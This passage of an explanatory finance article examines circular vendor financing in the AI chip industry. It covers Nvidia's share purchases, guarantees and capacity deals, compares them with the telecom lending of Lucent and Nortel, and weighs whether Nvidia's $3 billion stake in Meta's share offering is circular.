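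Money can also return to Nvidia through other companies. Nvidia invests in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI rents computing power from Oracle, and Oracle buys Nvidia's chips. Nobody can trace Nvidia's money through this chain, because OpenAI mixes it with money from other investors and from its customers.

The worry is that sales growth stops being a reliable sign of demand. Suppose a chip maker sells $100 million of chips one year, and its customers pay with their own money or that of outside investors. The next year, it invests $30 million in those customers and sells them $130 million of chips. Its sales have grown by 30%, but the outside money spent on its chips hasn't grown. This can still turn out well if the customers use the extra chips to earn more. If they don't, sales are likely to drop back as soon as the chip maker stops investing.

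### Five ways to finance a customer

The examples below use invented numbers. A startup wants to buy $100 million of chips that cost the supplier $25 million to make, which would give the supplier a profit margin close to Nvidia's. If the startup paid with outside investors' money, the supplier would earn $75 million and keep it whatever happened to the startup later.

**Buying shares.** The supplier buys $40 million of the startup's new shares, other investors buy $60 million, and the startup spends the whole $100 million on chips. If the startup fails and its shares become worthless, the supplier loses $40 million and the other investors lose $60 million.

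**Lending.** The supplier lends the startup the full $100 million. The startup repays $20 million before it fails, and the supplier recovers another $30 million by selling the used chips. It loses the remaining $50 million.

**Guaranteeing a debt or lease.** A bank lends the $100 million, and the supplier promises to cover any loss. After the same failure, the supplier pays the bank $50 million. It loses as much as it would have on its own loan, but because it puts up no cash at the start, it can support far more customers.

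**Promising to buy unused capacity.** The startup borrows from a bank and expects to rent out its chips for $50 million a year. The supplier promises to rent any capacity that other customers don't for three years. If half the capacity goes unsold, the supplier pays $25 million a year, or $75 million in total. In return it gets computing power, which may be worth something if its own engineers need it.

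**Leasing.** The supplier keeps the chips and rents them to the startup for $35 million a year over four years. The startup pays for one year and then fails, leaving the supplier with used chips worth $30 million. Often a separate company set up for the purpose owns the chips instead, and its investors and lenders take most of the loss.

| Form of support | Supplier's profit if all goes well | Supplier's profit if sales disappoint | Who else loses |
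|---|---|---|---|
| None | $75 million | $75 million | The startup's investors |
| Shares | $75 million, plus any gain on the shares | $35 million | The other shareholders |
| Loan | $75 million, plus interest | $25 million | The startup's shareholders |
| Guarantee | $75 million | $25 million | The startup's shareholders, but not the bank |
| Unused capacity | $75 million | $0, plus the use of the capacity | Possibly nobody |
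| Lease | $115 million | $40 million | The startup's shareholders |

The supplier doesn't lose money overall in any of these cases, because the chips cost so little to make. That helps to explain why Nvidia is willing to take such risks. A supplier with a 40% margin would have earned only $40 million on the sale, so the $50 million loss on the loan would have left it with an overall loss of $10 million. Even for Nvidia, though, these deals are less attractive when chips are scarce, because it could have sold the same chips to a customer with cash.

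### What happened to Lucent and Nortel

Telecom equipment makers financed their customers on a large scale around 2000. The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 had opened local phone markets to competition, and dozens of new companies raised money to build networks. Lucent, which had been AT&T's equipment business, and its Canadian rival Nortel competed for these companies' orders partly by offering to lend them the money to buy the equipment.

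By September 2000, Lucent had promised its customers up to about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, although they had used only part of it. Nortel's customer financing came to about $3.1 billion, and Cisco's to about $2.4 billion.

In 1998, Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, which provided wireless internet and phone connections to offices. Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. A court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it did not yet need so that Lucent could report the sales sooner. The court ordered Lucent to return a $188 million loan repayment, plus interest, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2009.

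Lucent set aside about $3.5 billion over its 2001 and 2002 fiscal years for customer loans and bills that it didn't expect to collect. But the collapse in orders hurt it much more. Its annual revenue, excluding the businesses it spun off, fell from about $29 billion in 2000 to about $12 billion in 2002.

Nortel reported a loss of $27.3 billion for 2001, mostly because it wrote down the value of companies it had bought at boom prices. Even if it had lost all $3.1 billion of its customer financing, that would have been only about 11% of the total. Vendor loans made the telecom crash worse for the equipment makers but weren't the main reason for their losses.

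### Is Nvidia in the same position?

In one respect, Nvidia's risk closely resembles that of Lucent, whose loans went bad just as its orders dried up. Some of the customers Nvidia supports are young companies that spend more than they earn and rely on investors to cover the difference. If investors lose interest in AI, those customers will buy fewer chips at the same time as Nvidia's shares in them lose value. James Kisner of Water Tower Research, an equity research firm, told Osmonbekov that this leaves Nvidia "double exposed".

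Nvidia's support is also larger than Lucent's was relative to revenue. Its $118 billion of guarantees and $32 billion of commitments to smaller cloud companies total $150 billion, or about 32% of a year's revenue at its latest quarterly rate. Lucent's $8.1 billion was about 24% of its revenue in 2000.

Nvidia's commitments are much smaller relative to its profits than Lucent's were. Lucent earned about $1.2 billion in fiscal 2000, so its commitments equaled almost seven years of profit. Nvidia could cover the full $150 billion with about seven months of profit. Losing all of it would be painful but wouldn't threaten the company unless its chip sales collapsed too.

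Nvidia's customers are also financially stronger than Lucent's were. More than half of Nvidia's data center revenue comes from hyperscalers, which had large profits long before the AI boom. Lucent sold to established phone companies too, but the newer phone companies it supplied had few other sources of money once the stock market fell.

AI chips are in short supply, whereas the telecom companies laid far more fiber than anyone used. This difference is less reassuring than it sounds, because a shortage can disappear quickly when buyers are ordering with borrowed money. In 2000, telecom equipment makers were struggling to keep up with orders, yet after the crash less than 5% of the fiber in the United States was carrying traffic.

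Chips are also worse collateral than fiber. Fiber laid in 2000 was still useful 20 years later, after new owners had bought it cheaply, while a GPU loses much of its value within a few years.

### Nvidia's main investments

Many of the largest figures in the news are the most that Nvidia might invest or pay. The table covers its best-known arrangements with customers.

| Company | Announced support | Date | Position by late 2026 |
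|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $100 billion in shares | September 2025 | Replaced by a smaller investment |
| OpenAI | $30 billion in shares | February 2026 | Part of a $110 billion funding round |
| Anthropic | Up to $10 billion in shares | November 2025 | Nvidia has invested |
| CoreWeave | $6.3 billion agreement covering unsold capacity | September 2025 | Runs until April 2032 |
| CoreWeave | $2 billion in shares | January 2026 | Bought at $87.20 a share |
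| xAI | Up to $2 billion in shares, reportedly | October 2025 | Nvidia joined the funding round; xAI is now part of SpaceX |
| Nebius | $2 billion in shares | March 2026 | Announced with a plan to build data centers |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Undisclosed amount in shares | March 2026 | Announced with a plan for at least one gigawatt of Nvidia systems |

Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was the most plainly circular. Nvidia would have invested about $10 billion for each gigawatt of its systems that OpenAI installed, up to 10 gigawatts. The companies signed a nonbinding letter of intent but never signed a final contract on those terms. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, and other investors provided nearly three quarters of the money in that round.

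Anthropic, the maker of Claude, agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, which would run it on Nvidia systems. Microsoft also promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, so Microsoft and Nvidia together could invest up to $15 billion, half of what Anthropic agreed to spend. Nvidia would not receive all of that spending, because Microsoft would use part of it for buildings, electricity and staff.

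Under the xAI deal, according to press reports from October 2025, a separate company would raise up to $20 billion, buy Nvidia GPUs and rent them to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The investors would own the chips, so they could rent them to someone else if xAI stopped paying.

Nvidia has also rented back chips it had sold. In September 2025, The Information reported that Nvidia would pay Lambda, a small cloud company, $1.5 billion over several years to use GPUs that Lambda had bought from Nvidia. Nvidia needs a lot of computing for its own research, so the deal may have been useful to it. But the deal also gave Lambda a dependable customer, which makes it easier for Lambda to borrow money for more chips.

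Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, is harder to assess. One gigawatt of Nvidia systems costs tens of billions of dollars, far more than a young company is likely to earn soon, so it will have to raise most of the money from investors. Nvidia hasn't disclosed how much it contributed.

Not all of Nvidia's largest investments outside this group are circular. For example, it bought $5 billion of Intel shares in December 2025, but it values Intel mainly as a partner in designing processors. Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, has said that helping suppliers expand is a very good use of its money. In such cases, Nvidia is paying to increase the supply of its chips, not the demand for them.

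### The Ohio guarantee

Nvidia's largest promise would cover debt for a planned 10-gigawatt data center campus for OpenAI in Ohio. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* that Nvidia was in talks in July 2026 to guarantee $250 billion of debt for the campus. The plan included another $350 billion of financing for the chips.

Nvidia never gave a guarantee of that size. The deal it signed in August is capped at $105 billion, according to *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026). *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) described the change as a cut in Nvidia's initial commitment.

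Nvidia's backing fell mostly because the August deal covers a smaller project. The first phase is 4.25 gigawatts, according to *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026). The July plan would have provided $25 billion of backing per gigawatt, compared with up to $24.7 billion under the August deal. If Nvidia later backed all 8 gigawatts in Lilly's headline on the same terms, the total would be almost $200 billion.

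Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, the SoftBank-backed company developing the site.

The contract is a residual value guaranty, a promise that an asset will be worth at least a set amount at a later date. It covers the data centers and related power and transmission costs, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center* (2026). It doesn't cover OpenAI's rent. Under a typical guarantee of this kind, if OpenAI defaulted on its lease and buildings guaranteed at $10 billion were worth only $6 billion, Nvidia would pay the $4 billion difference. If another tenant took over at the same rent, Nvidia might owe nothing.

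That is safer than promising to pay OpenAI's rent for 20 years. But the risk is greatest when the industry has built too many data centers, because they would then be most likely to lose value and OpenAI would be more likely to default. Nvidia's chip sales would also suffer in those conditions.

In return, Nvidia gets a customer for its equipment. The site will host only Nvidia systems, with limited exceptions, under 20-year leases to OpenAI, Kress said in a statement quoted in Jon Peddie Research's *nvidia financial results for q226 fy27* (2026). The July plan's $350 billion for 10 gigawatts comes to $35 billion of chips per gigawatt. At that rate, 4.25 gigawatts would need about $149 billion of chips, which would earn Nvidia roughly $111 billion in gross profit at its current margin. Nvidia could pay out the full $105 billion and still have a little of that profit left, provided someone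 had already paid for all the chips.

### What Nvidia has paid and what it has promised

Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers reached $540 billion in October 2026, Shilov reports. About $390 billion of that is for Nvidia's suppliers rather than its customers. The rest matches the $118 billion of guarantees plus the $32 billion promised to "neoclouds", smaller companies that buy Nvidia's chips and rent out computing power.

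| Item | Amount | Has Nvidia paid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stock bought in nine months | $58.1 billion | Yes |
| Commitments to neoclouds | $32 billion | Not yet |
| Guarantees | Up to $118 billion | Only if partners default |

The stock purchases were nearly 12 times the $4.95 billion Nvidia spent in the same period of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic could account for as much as $40 billion of the total. Nvidia says its investments focus on leading AI labs, "infrastructure financiers" and other private companies, so the total includes investments in some companies that don't buy chips.

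The $118 billion is the most Nvidia could owe, and only if partners defaulted and other conditions applied, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The total rose by $9.5 billion in three months. Since the Ohio guarantee stayed at $105 billion, Nvidia's other guarantees must have grown from about $3.5 billion to about $13 billion. In July, those other guarantees covered data center leases for AI cloud companies.

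Nvidia has itself signed data center leases of about 15 years, starting in its 2028 and 2029 fiscal years. It expects to pass the leases on to other companies. If it can't find any, it will have to pay the rent.

In August, Nvidia also announced plans with Apollo, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and other investment firms to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure over time. The plans were still subject to final agreements. This financing would be much less circular than Nvidia's own investments if the outside investors took the full risk, but guarantees from Nvidia would shift much of that risk back to it.

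### When does a payment to a customer reduce revenue?

Under US accounting rules, a payment from a supplier to its customer normally counts as a discount. If a chip maker sells $100 million of chips and pays the buyer $10 million without getting anything in return, it reports $90 million in revenue.

The exception is a payment for something separate that the customer provides at a fair price. If the $10 million buys computing time worth $10 million, the chip maker reports $100 million of revenue and a $10 million expense. If the computing time is worth $7 million, the extra $3 million is a discount, and revenue is $97 million. If the chip maker can't reasonably estimate the computing time's value, it has to deduct the whole $10 million from revenue.

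Accountants generally apply the same reasoning to shares. A supplier that pays $10 million for shares worth $10 million has exchanged cash for an asset, so its revenue stays at $100 million. The main difficulty is deciding what shares in a private company are worth. It helps if independent investors paid the same price in the same round, as they did when Nvidia invested in OpenAI.

A completely circular deal can still follow accounting rules if the supplier paid a fair price for its investment. For example, if a chip maker pays a fair $40 million for a customer's shares and the customer spends all of it on chips the next day, the chip maker can report $40 million of sales. Arguments about circular financing often don't get resolved because one side points out that the accounts are correct while the other is asking whether the sales will last.

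When a supplier gives shares to its customer, as AMD does through its warrant for Meta, it usually subtracts the value of those shares from its revenue as it delivers the chips.

Other forms of support have their own rules:

- A supplier that sells on credit can report the sale only if the customer will probably pay.
- A guarantee starts as a liability equal to its estimated fair value, which is usually far below the maximum. For the Ohio guarantee, each percentage point of probability that Nvidia will have to pay the full amount is worth about $1 billion.
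- If a supplier has to buy its chips back, or has the right to, the deal may count as a lease or a loan instead of a sale.

All three rules depend on managers' judgment. A company that is too optimistic about its customers will report sales too early and understate the cost of its guarantees. Kress reportedly raised this kind of concern inside Nvidia in the spring of 2026, asking how the company chose the borrowers it supported and how it valued the guarantees (Estrada, 2026, *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia's SEC probe puts CFO Colette*).

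Gains and losses on Nvidia's shareholdings count toward its profit but not its revenue. In the latest quarter, they came to a net gain of $1.8 billion, less than 3% of its net income.

### Is demand for Nvidia's chips inflated?

Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against Enron before it collapsed, asked in 2025 why sellers would need to subsidize their buyers if demand for computing was unlimited. A reasonable answer is that a fast-growing company can have plenty of customers and still lack the cash to buy equipment that will take years to pay for itself. Ordinary lenders may also be wary of accepting chips as collateral, while Nvidia knows better than any bank what a used GPU is worth.

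Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against US mortgages before 2008, went further in November 2025, arguing that real demand from end users was tiny and that suppliers were funding nearly all the customers. Burry had disclosed bets against Nvidia, so he stood to gain if its share price fell. His claim fits poorly with Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers, which still pay for much of their equipment with profits from advertising, software and shopping.

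Central bankers have worried more about losses spreading between companies than about inflated sales. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 warned that AI companies were becoming more dependent on each other and on borrowed money, so a fall in share prices could also cause losses for lenders. Two months earlier, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, was less worried because companies were paying for the boom with relatively little debt. The boom has since come to rely more on debt, and in the past year Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion for one campus.

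Nvidia answered its critics in a memo to analysts in November 2025. It said its investments were small relative to its revenue, that the companies it invested in earned most of their revenue from customers other than Nvidia, and that it didn't rely on vendor financing to grow.

The point about size was fair at the time. Nvidia's stock purchases in the first nine months of that fiscal year were about 3% of its revenue. In the same period a year later, they were close to 20%, assuming revenue of roughly $290 billion. If the recipients had spent every dollar on Nvidia chips, about 80% of Nvidia's revenue would still have come from other money. The true share is probably higher, because AI labs also spend on salaries and electricity, and some of the investments went to companies that aren't customers.

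However, comparing Nvidia's investments with its revenue understates Nvidia's influence, because a guarantee can support sales without Nvidia spending anything. The hyperscalers also depend partly on the companies Nvidia supports. In January 2026, Microsoft said that OpenAI made up about 45% of its $625 billion in contracted future business. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Microsoft would need fewer chips, even though Nvidia has never financed Microsoft.

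Whether the labs can eventually cover their own costs therefore matters more than any single investment. Kathryn Harrigan, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Estrada that Nvidia's support makes it harder to know how many chips customers would buy without it. Nvidia could make this easier to judge by publishing how much of its revenue comes from companies it has invested in or guaranteed.

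The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is also examining Nvidia's accounting, though nobody has reported that circular financing is the reason. The investigation is at an early stage and may not lead to charges, according to *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026). One known question is whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors. Press reports have also pointed to a change in how Nvidia reports sales by country, which is separate from its investments.

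On November 17, Kress, then interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective" in its support for other companies. Six days later, the board reinstated Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia when it made most of these deals.

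## Is Nvidia's stake in Meta circular financing?

Nvidia's stake in Meta fits a loose definition of circular financing, because Meta will probably spend some of the $3 billion on Nvidia's chips. It doesn't fit the version that worries investors most, in which a customer can't afford the chips without the supplier's money. Meta could easily have done without Nvidia's money in October 2026.

### What people said about the deal

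Reuters said the chip makers' interest in Meta's offering added to concern about circular flows of capital. TechSpot linked Nvidia's investment to the same concern, because Nvidia was putting money into a customer that planned to deploy more Nvidia hardware.

*英伟达向Meta投资30亿元 AI循环交易延伸至美股七巨头* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news group Caixin (财新网), called the investment another circular deal led by chip makers. It was also Nvidia's first such deal with another member of the "Magnificent Seven", a group of giant US technology companies that includes Apple and Microsoft.

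Caixin counts a deal as circular if any part of the money comes back as chip orders, which is a very broad definition. By the same standard, it would be circular for a bakery to buy a few newly issued shares in a supermarket chain that sells its bread, even if the sum were trivial for the chain.

Jadeja (2026) asked in *NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom May Invest in Meta, Their Own Biggest Customer* whether the suppliers' interest showed confidence in Meta's spending or "something far more calculated", though it could easily show both.

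*Nvidia's web of AI bets*, a Hürriyet Daily News article prompted by the Meta stake, quotes three experts on Nvidia's investments. Michael Cusumano of the MIT Sloan School of Management and Gil Luria of the brokerage D.A. Davidson were mostly favorable, while Paulo Carvão of the Harvard Kennedy School was more worried. But their quoted remarks are about Nvidia's investments in general, and none mentions Meta.

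Cape Fear Advisors compared the deal with the warrant AMD gave Meta in February. It said equity had changed hands "twice in eight months, and only once carried a concession", which was the penny price in AMD's warrant.

Jensen Huang's resignation became public five days before Nvidia's November 17 earnings call, giving investors a more urgent worry than circular financing. On the call, Colette Kress promised only in general terms that Nvidia would be selective about supporting other companies.

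### How large is $3 billion?

The $3 billion investment is small for either company. The table uses Meta's spending forecast, figures from its filing as reported by EconoTimes, and Nvidia's results for the quarter that ended October 25.

| Compared with | Total | $3 billion as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's planned capital expenditure in 2026 | $135–145 billion | 2.1–2.2% |
| Meta's cash from operations, January to September 2026 | $97 billion | 3.1% |
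| Meta's cash and securities at the end of September | About $82 billion | 3.7% |
| Nvidia's revenue in one quarter | $115.8 billion | 2.6% |
| Nvidia's dividends and share buybacks in one quarter | $28.1 billion | 10.7% |

Meta's operations brought in about $355 million a day in the first nine months of the year, enough to match Nvidia's $3 billion investment every eight and a half days. Meta was due to spend that much on data centers and chips in about eight days.

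### Could Meta have bought the chips without the money?

Meta almost certainly could have done without Nvidia's $3 billion. Its cash and securities were worth more than 27 times that amount, and investors had ordered about five times as much common stock as Meta was selling.

The order figure is somewhat uncertain because it comes from unnamed people. 杨 attributes it to Bloomberg, and 第一财经's *Meta 250亿美元股票发行认购需求约为发行规模五倍* (2026) gives the same numbers, probably from the same people. But the answer would change only if the figure were badly wrong.

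If Nvidia had not invested, another investor would have bought the same Meta shares at the same price, and Meta would have had the same amount to spend. The investment therefore probably added nothing directly to Nvidia's chip sales.

Things are very different for a customer that has run out of other money. Suppose a small cloud company has already spent everything its owners put in, and its lenders will provide $4 for every new $1 from shareholders. A chip maker buys $1 billion of its shares, the lenders add $4 billion, and the company spends the whole $5 billion on chips. The numbers are invented, and a real company would also need buildings and power, but the example shows how an investment can create sales:

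| | Small cloud company | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's investment | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| What happens if the supplier stays out | The lenders stay out too | Another investor buys the shares |
| Extra chip sales from the investment | $5 billion | Probably close to zero |

At a gross margin of 75%, the supplier would make $3.75 billion on those chips. It would still be $2.75 billion ahead if its shares in the cloud company became worthless. Outsiders can therefore learn little about demand from sales to such a customer.

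Some real cloud companies were close to this position in October. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI computing power, fell by at least 30% that month as investors worried about tighter credit. Elon Musk claimed that lenders had largely stopped backing such companies unless they had substantial revenue from other sources, according to TechSpot's *Meta plans $95 billion stock offering to fuel AI spending* (2026). He predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 of them but said established businesses could still borrow. Musk isn't a neutral observer, because his company SpaceX also borrows to buy GPUs, but the fall in share prices is consistent with his claim.

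Luria similarly says in Hürriyet Daily News that demand is weaker when Nvidia gives CoreWeave money to buy Nvidia's chips than when Microsoft buys them, because Microsoft's customer OpenAI has business customers willing to pay. Meta is much closer to Microsoft's position, since advertisers pay it about $63 billion a quarter. The chips it buys for Muse are a partial exception, because Muse has earned very little so far.

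The answer could change in later years. Meta has told its directors that it may need hundreds of billions of dollars in outside funding, and investors may not always order five times what it wants to sell.

### Did the chip orders depend on the investment?

No published condition links Nvidia's investment to Meta's chip purchases. Meta's filing called the chip makers' interest nonbinding, which would be an odd description if they had agreed to invest in exchange for chip orders. US securities law also makes a company liable for leaving important facts out of a prospectus, so Meta would have taken a legal risk by hiding a promise to buy billions of dollars of chips in return.

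Meta agreed to buy "millions" of Nvidia GPUs in February, eight months before the share sale, so that agreement is unlikely to have been a reward for the investment. Meta's plan to expand its use of Vera Rubin is more suspect, because Nvidia announced it together with the investment. But Meta has said only that it intends to expand, and nobody has identified a particular order that the $3 billion could have paid for.

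Nvidia's abandoned 2025 plan for OpenAI and AMD's warrant for Meta both explicitly made the supplier's support conditional on how much of its hardware the customer took.

The public documents don't rule out an informal understanding. The companies haven't published their chip contracts, and their chief executives could agree to help each other without writing it down. If Nvidia later gives Meta an unusually low price or early deliveries, outsiders probably won't find out.

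Some of the money will go back to Nvidia whether or not the deal requires it, because Meta already buys a lot from Nvidia. According to 杨, Meta said it would spend all the money it raised on AI infrastructure and the development of "personal superintelligence", Mark Zuckerberg's name for an extremely capable AI assistant for each person.

### Did Nvidia pay the same price as other investors?

Nvidia seems to have paid the same price for its Meta shares as other investors. The price matters because a supplier can hide a discount on its products by overpaying for its customer's shares. If Nvidia had paid $750 a share for stock that other investors could buy at $625, its $3 billion would have bought 4 million shares worth $2.5 billion. The extra $500 million would have had the same effect as cutting Meta's chip bill by that amount.

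The evidence that Nvidia paid the public price is indirect. The terms Cape Fear Advisors described applied to the chip makers' interest, and EconoTimes points out that Meta's October 26 filing did not confirm the $3 billion purchase itself.

Nvidia may have received one favor, in how the shares were allocated. Investors ordered five times as many shares as were available, so on average they got about a fifth of what they asked for. If Nvidia asked for $3 billion of common stock and got all of it, Meta and its banks treated it much better than most investors. But that would have been a favor from the customer to the supplier, the reverse of what critics have in mind. It would also have been worth little, since the stock closed below $625 the next day.

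A fair price for the shares doesn't prove that the chips were fairly priced. Meta may get a large discount from Nvidia, as big buyers often do. But any discount would reduce Nvidia's reported revenue, so it wouldn't make demand look stronger than it is.

### Who loses if demand for AI falls short?

Meta's other shareholders would bear almost all of the loss if its stock fell. If the price halved from $625, they would lose about $800 billion. Nvidia would lose $1.5 billion, or about two days of its profit at the latest quarterly rate.

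As far as the published terms show, Nvidia has promised Meta nothing beyond the share purchase. It has not guaranteed Meta's debts or data center leases, or agreed to rent computing capacity that Meta can't use. If demand fell, Meta would still have to pay for any chips it had ordered on firm terms. CoreWeave, by contrast, can require Nvidia to take up to $6.3 billion of unsold capacity, so Nvidia would bear some of CoreWeave's losses.

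Nvidia would still suffer if Meta cut its spending, but mainly through lost sales. Meta's purchases from Nvidia are undisclosed. If they were $8.7 billion a quarter, roughly the average for Nvidia's four biggest customers in late 2025, halving them would cost Nvidia about $3.3 billion in gross profit every quarter, more than the whole stake is worth. Nvidia faced this risk before it bought the shares.

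Nvidia hasn't said whether it has hedged its Meta stake against a fall in price. If it has, it could lose even less than these figures suggest.

### What the critics can say in reply

The critics' best reply is that the deal could matter regardless of its size, because interest from three chip makers at once may have encouraged other investors to buy.

If the chip makers' interest raised the price of the common stock by even 1%, Meta gained $250 million. If the effect lasted into 2027, Meta could gain up to $600 million more from the planned $60 billion sale of nonvoting shares.

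Nvidia's purchase is weak evidence that Meta's shares are worth their price, however, because Nvidia can profit from Meta's spending even if the shares do badly. Suppose the stake lost 20%, or $600 million. At Nvidia's gross margin, about $800 million of extra chip sales to Meta would offset the loss, and that is only about 0.6% of Meta's yearly capital expenditure. Nvidia could therefore have a good reason to buy shares it considered overpriced, unlike a pension fund, which sells Meta nothing.

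The same critics can argue that cross-shareholdings tie the companies' share prices together, because a fall in a customer's shares also reduces the value of Nvidia's stake. Carvão thinks the overlapping investments increase the risk that trouble at one weak company will spread to others. The effect of the Meta stake alone is tiny. If it became worthless, Nvidia would lose about 12 cents per share, compared with the $2.70 it earned in the latest quarter. Meta's chip purchases already link the two stocks much more strongly.

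The most serious worry is that the deal sets a pattern. Nvidia's $3 billion was 8% of the $37.5 billion of stock that Meta priced in October. If Meta eventually raised $300 billion and Nvidia again bought 8%, Nvidia would invest $24 billion, about a fifth of its latest quarterly revenue. Other large customers might ask for the same support.

That still wouldn't matter much while other investors were eager to buy. But suppose they would take only $270 billion of the $300 billion and the chip makers bought the rest. Suppliers would then be paying for data centers that nobody else wanted to finance, and they would make some of their sales only because they had provided the money. Ken Griffin, founder of the investment firm Citadel, warned in October that investors were "almost certainly" in an AI bubble. If he is right, Meta may need its suppliers' money sooner than the strong demand in October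 suggested.

Nvidia also has more reason than most suppliers to keep its big customers spending. Two direct customers accounted for 22% and 14% of its revenue in its 2026 fiscal year. (These may be manufacturers that build servers for other companies, so neither is necessarily Meta.)

### Why Nvidia might have wanted the shares

Nvidia's defenders usually argue that it invests where others won't. Luria says it finds parts of the AI industry that aren't investing enough and fills the gaps, a strategy that is "unprecedented" but "appears to be working". Huang has argued that leading AI labs are the first startups to need tens of billions of dollars rather than millions. Both are reasonable defenses of Nvidia's investments in startups, but they do little to explain the Meta stake, because Meta isn't a startup and there was no gap to fill.

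Cusumano's explanation is more useful here. Nvidia makes so much money that it is "essentially becoming a bank", and it has few better uses for the cash. If it ran its own data centers, it would compete with its biggest customers and might provoke antitrust complaints. It is also buying back its own stock on a large scale. In September, its board approved another $150 billion of buybacks, leaving about $227 billion authorized at the end of the quarter. A $3 billion investment in Meta hardly reduces what is left for shareholders.

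Nvidia probably did not invest mainly for the return on the Meta shares, though. If the shares rose by 10%, Nvidia would gain $300 million, which it earns in about 10 hours.

Closer engineering ties are a more plausible motive, since better performance on its hardware would help Nvidia win Meta's next order. But Nvidia didn't need shares for that, because its engineers were already working with Meta's under the February agreement. A stake of less than 0.2% also gives Nvidia no claim on the time of Meta's engineers.

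Goodwill is probably the best explanation for Nvidia's investment. Meta had other suppliers to choose from, and Nvidia could show support at almost no cost, because it received shares worth about what it paid and can probably sell them later. Meta's managers may remember that support when they next negotiate with Nvidia, although outsiders cannot measure its value. Critics are right to call this motive commercial, but seeking goodwill is very different from paying for Meta's chips.

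The shortage of AI chips also supports the defenders. Nvidia could have sold any chips Meta didn't buy to other customers, so it had little need to prop up Meta's orders. On the November call, Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth for fiscal 2028, which starts in early 2027, from 70% to roughly 75%, according to Kerravala.

Carvão expects demand to keep growing for 12 to 18 months before it begins to level off, while Cusumano expects it to stay high for three to five years. By Carvão's estimate, growth would begin to slow between late 2027 and the spring of 2028, when Meta may still be selling stock. An investment by Nvidia at that point would deserve more suspicion than the one in October 2026, because Nvidia would have fewer other buyers for its chips.

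### How far does the label fit?

The stake is vendor financing, and it is circular to the extent that the money comes back to Nvidia. Meta doesn't disclose how much of it does. If Nvidia gets about 45% of what Meta invests, as the $8.7 billion average would imply, $1.35 billion of the $3 billion would return to it, or about 1.2% of its revenue in one quarter. The true figure could be much lower or higher.

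The investment inflates Nvidia's sales only if Meta would have bought fewer chips without the money, and there is no good evidence that it would have. The term "circular financing" fairly describes where some of the $3 billion may go, but it does not explain well why Meta buys Nvidia's chips. It fits Nvidia's support for small cloud companies much better, because some of them would struggle to find the money elsewhere.
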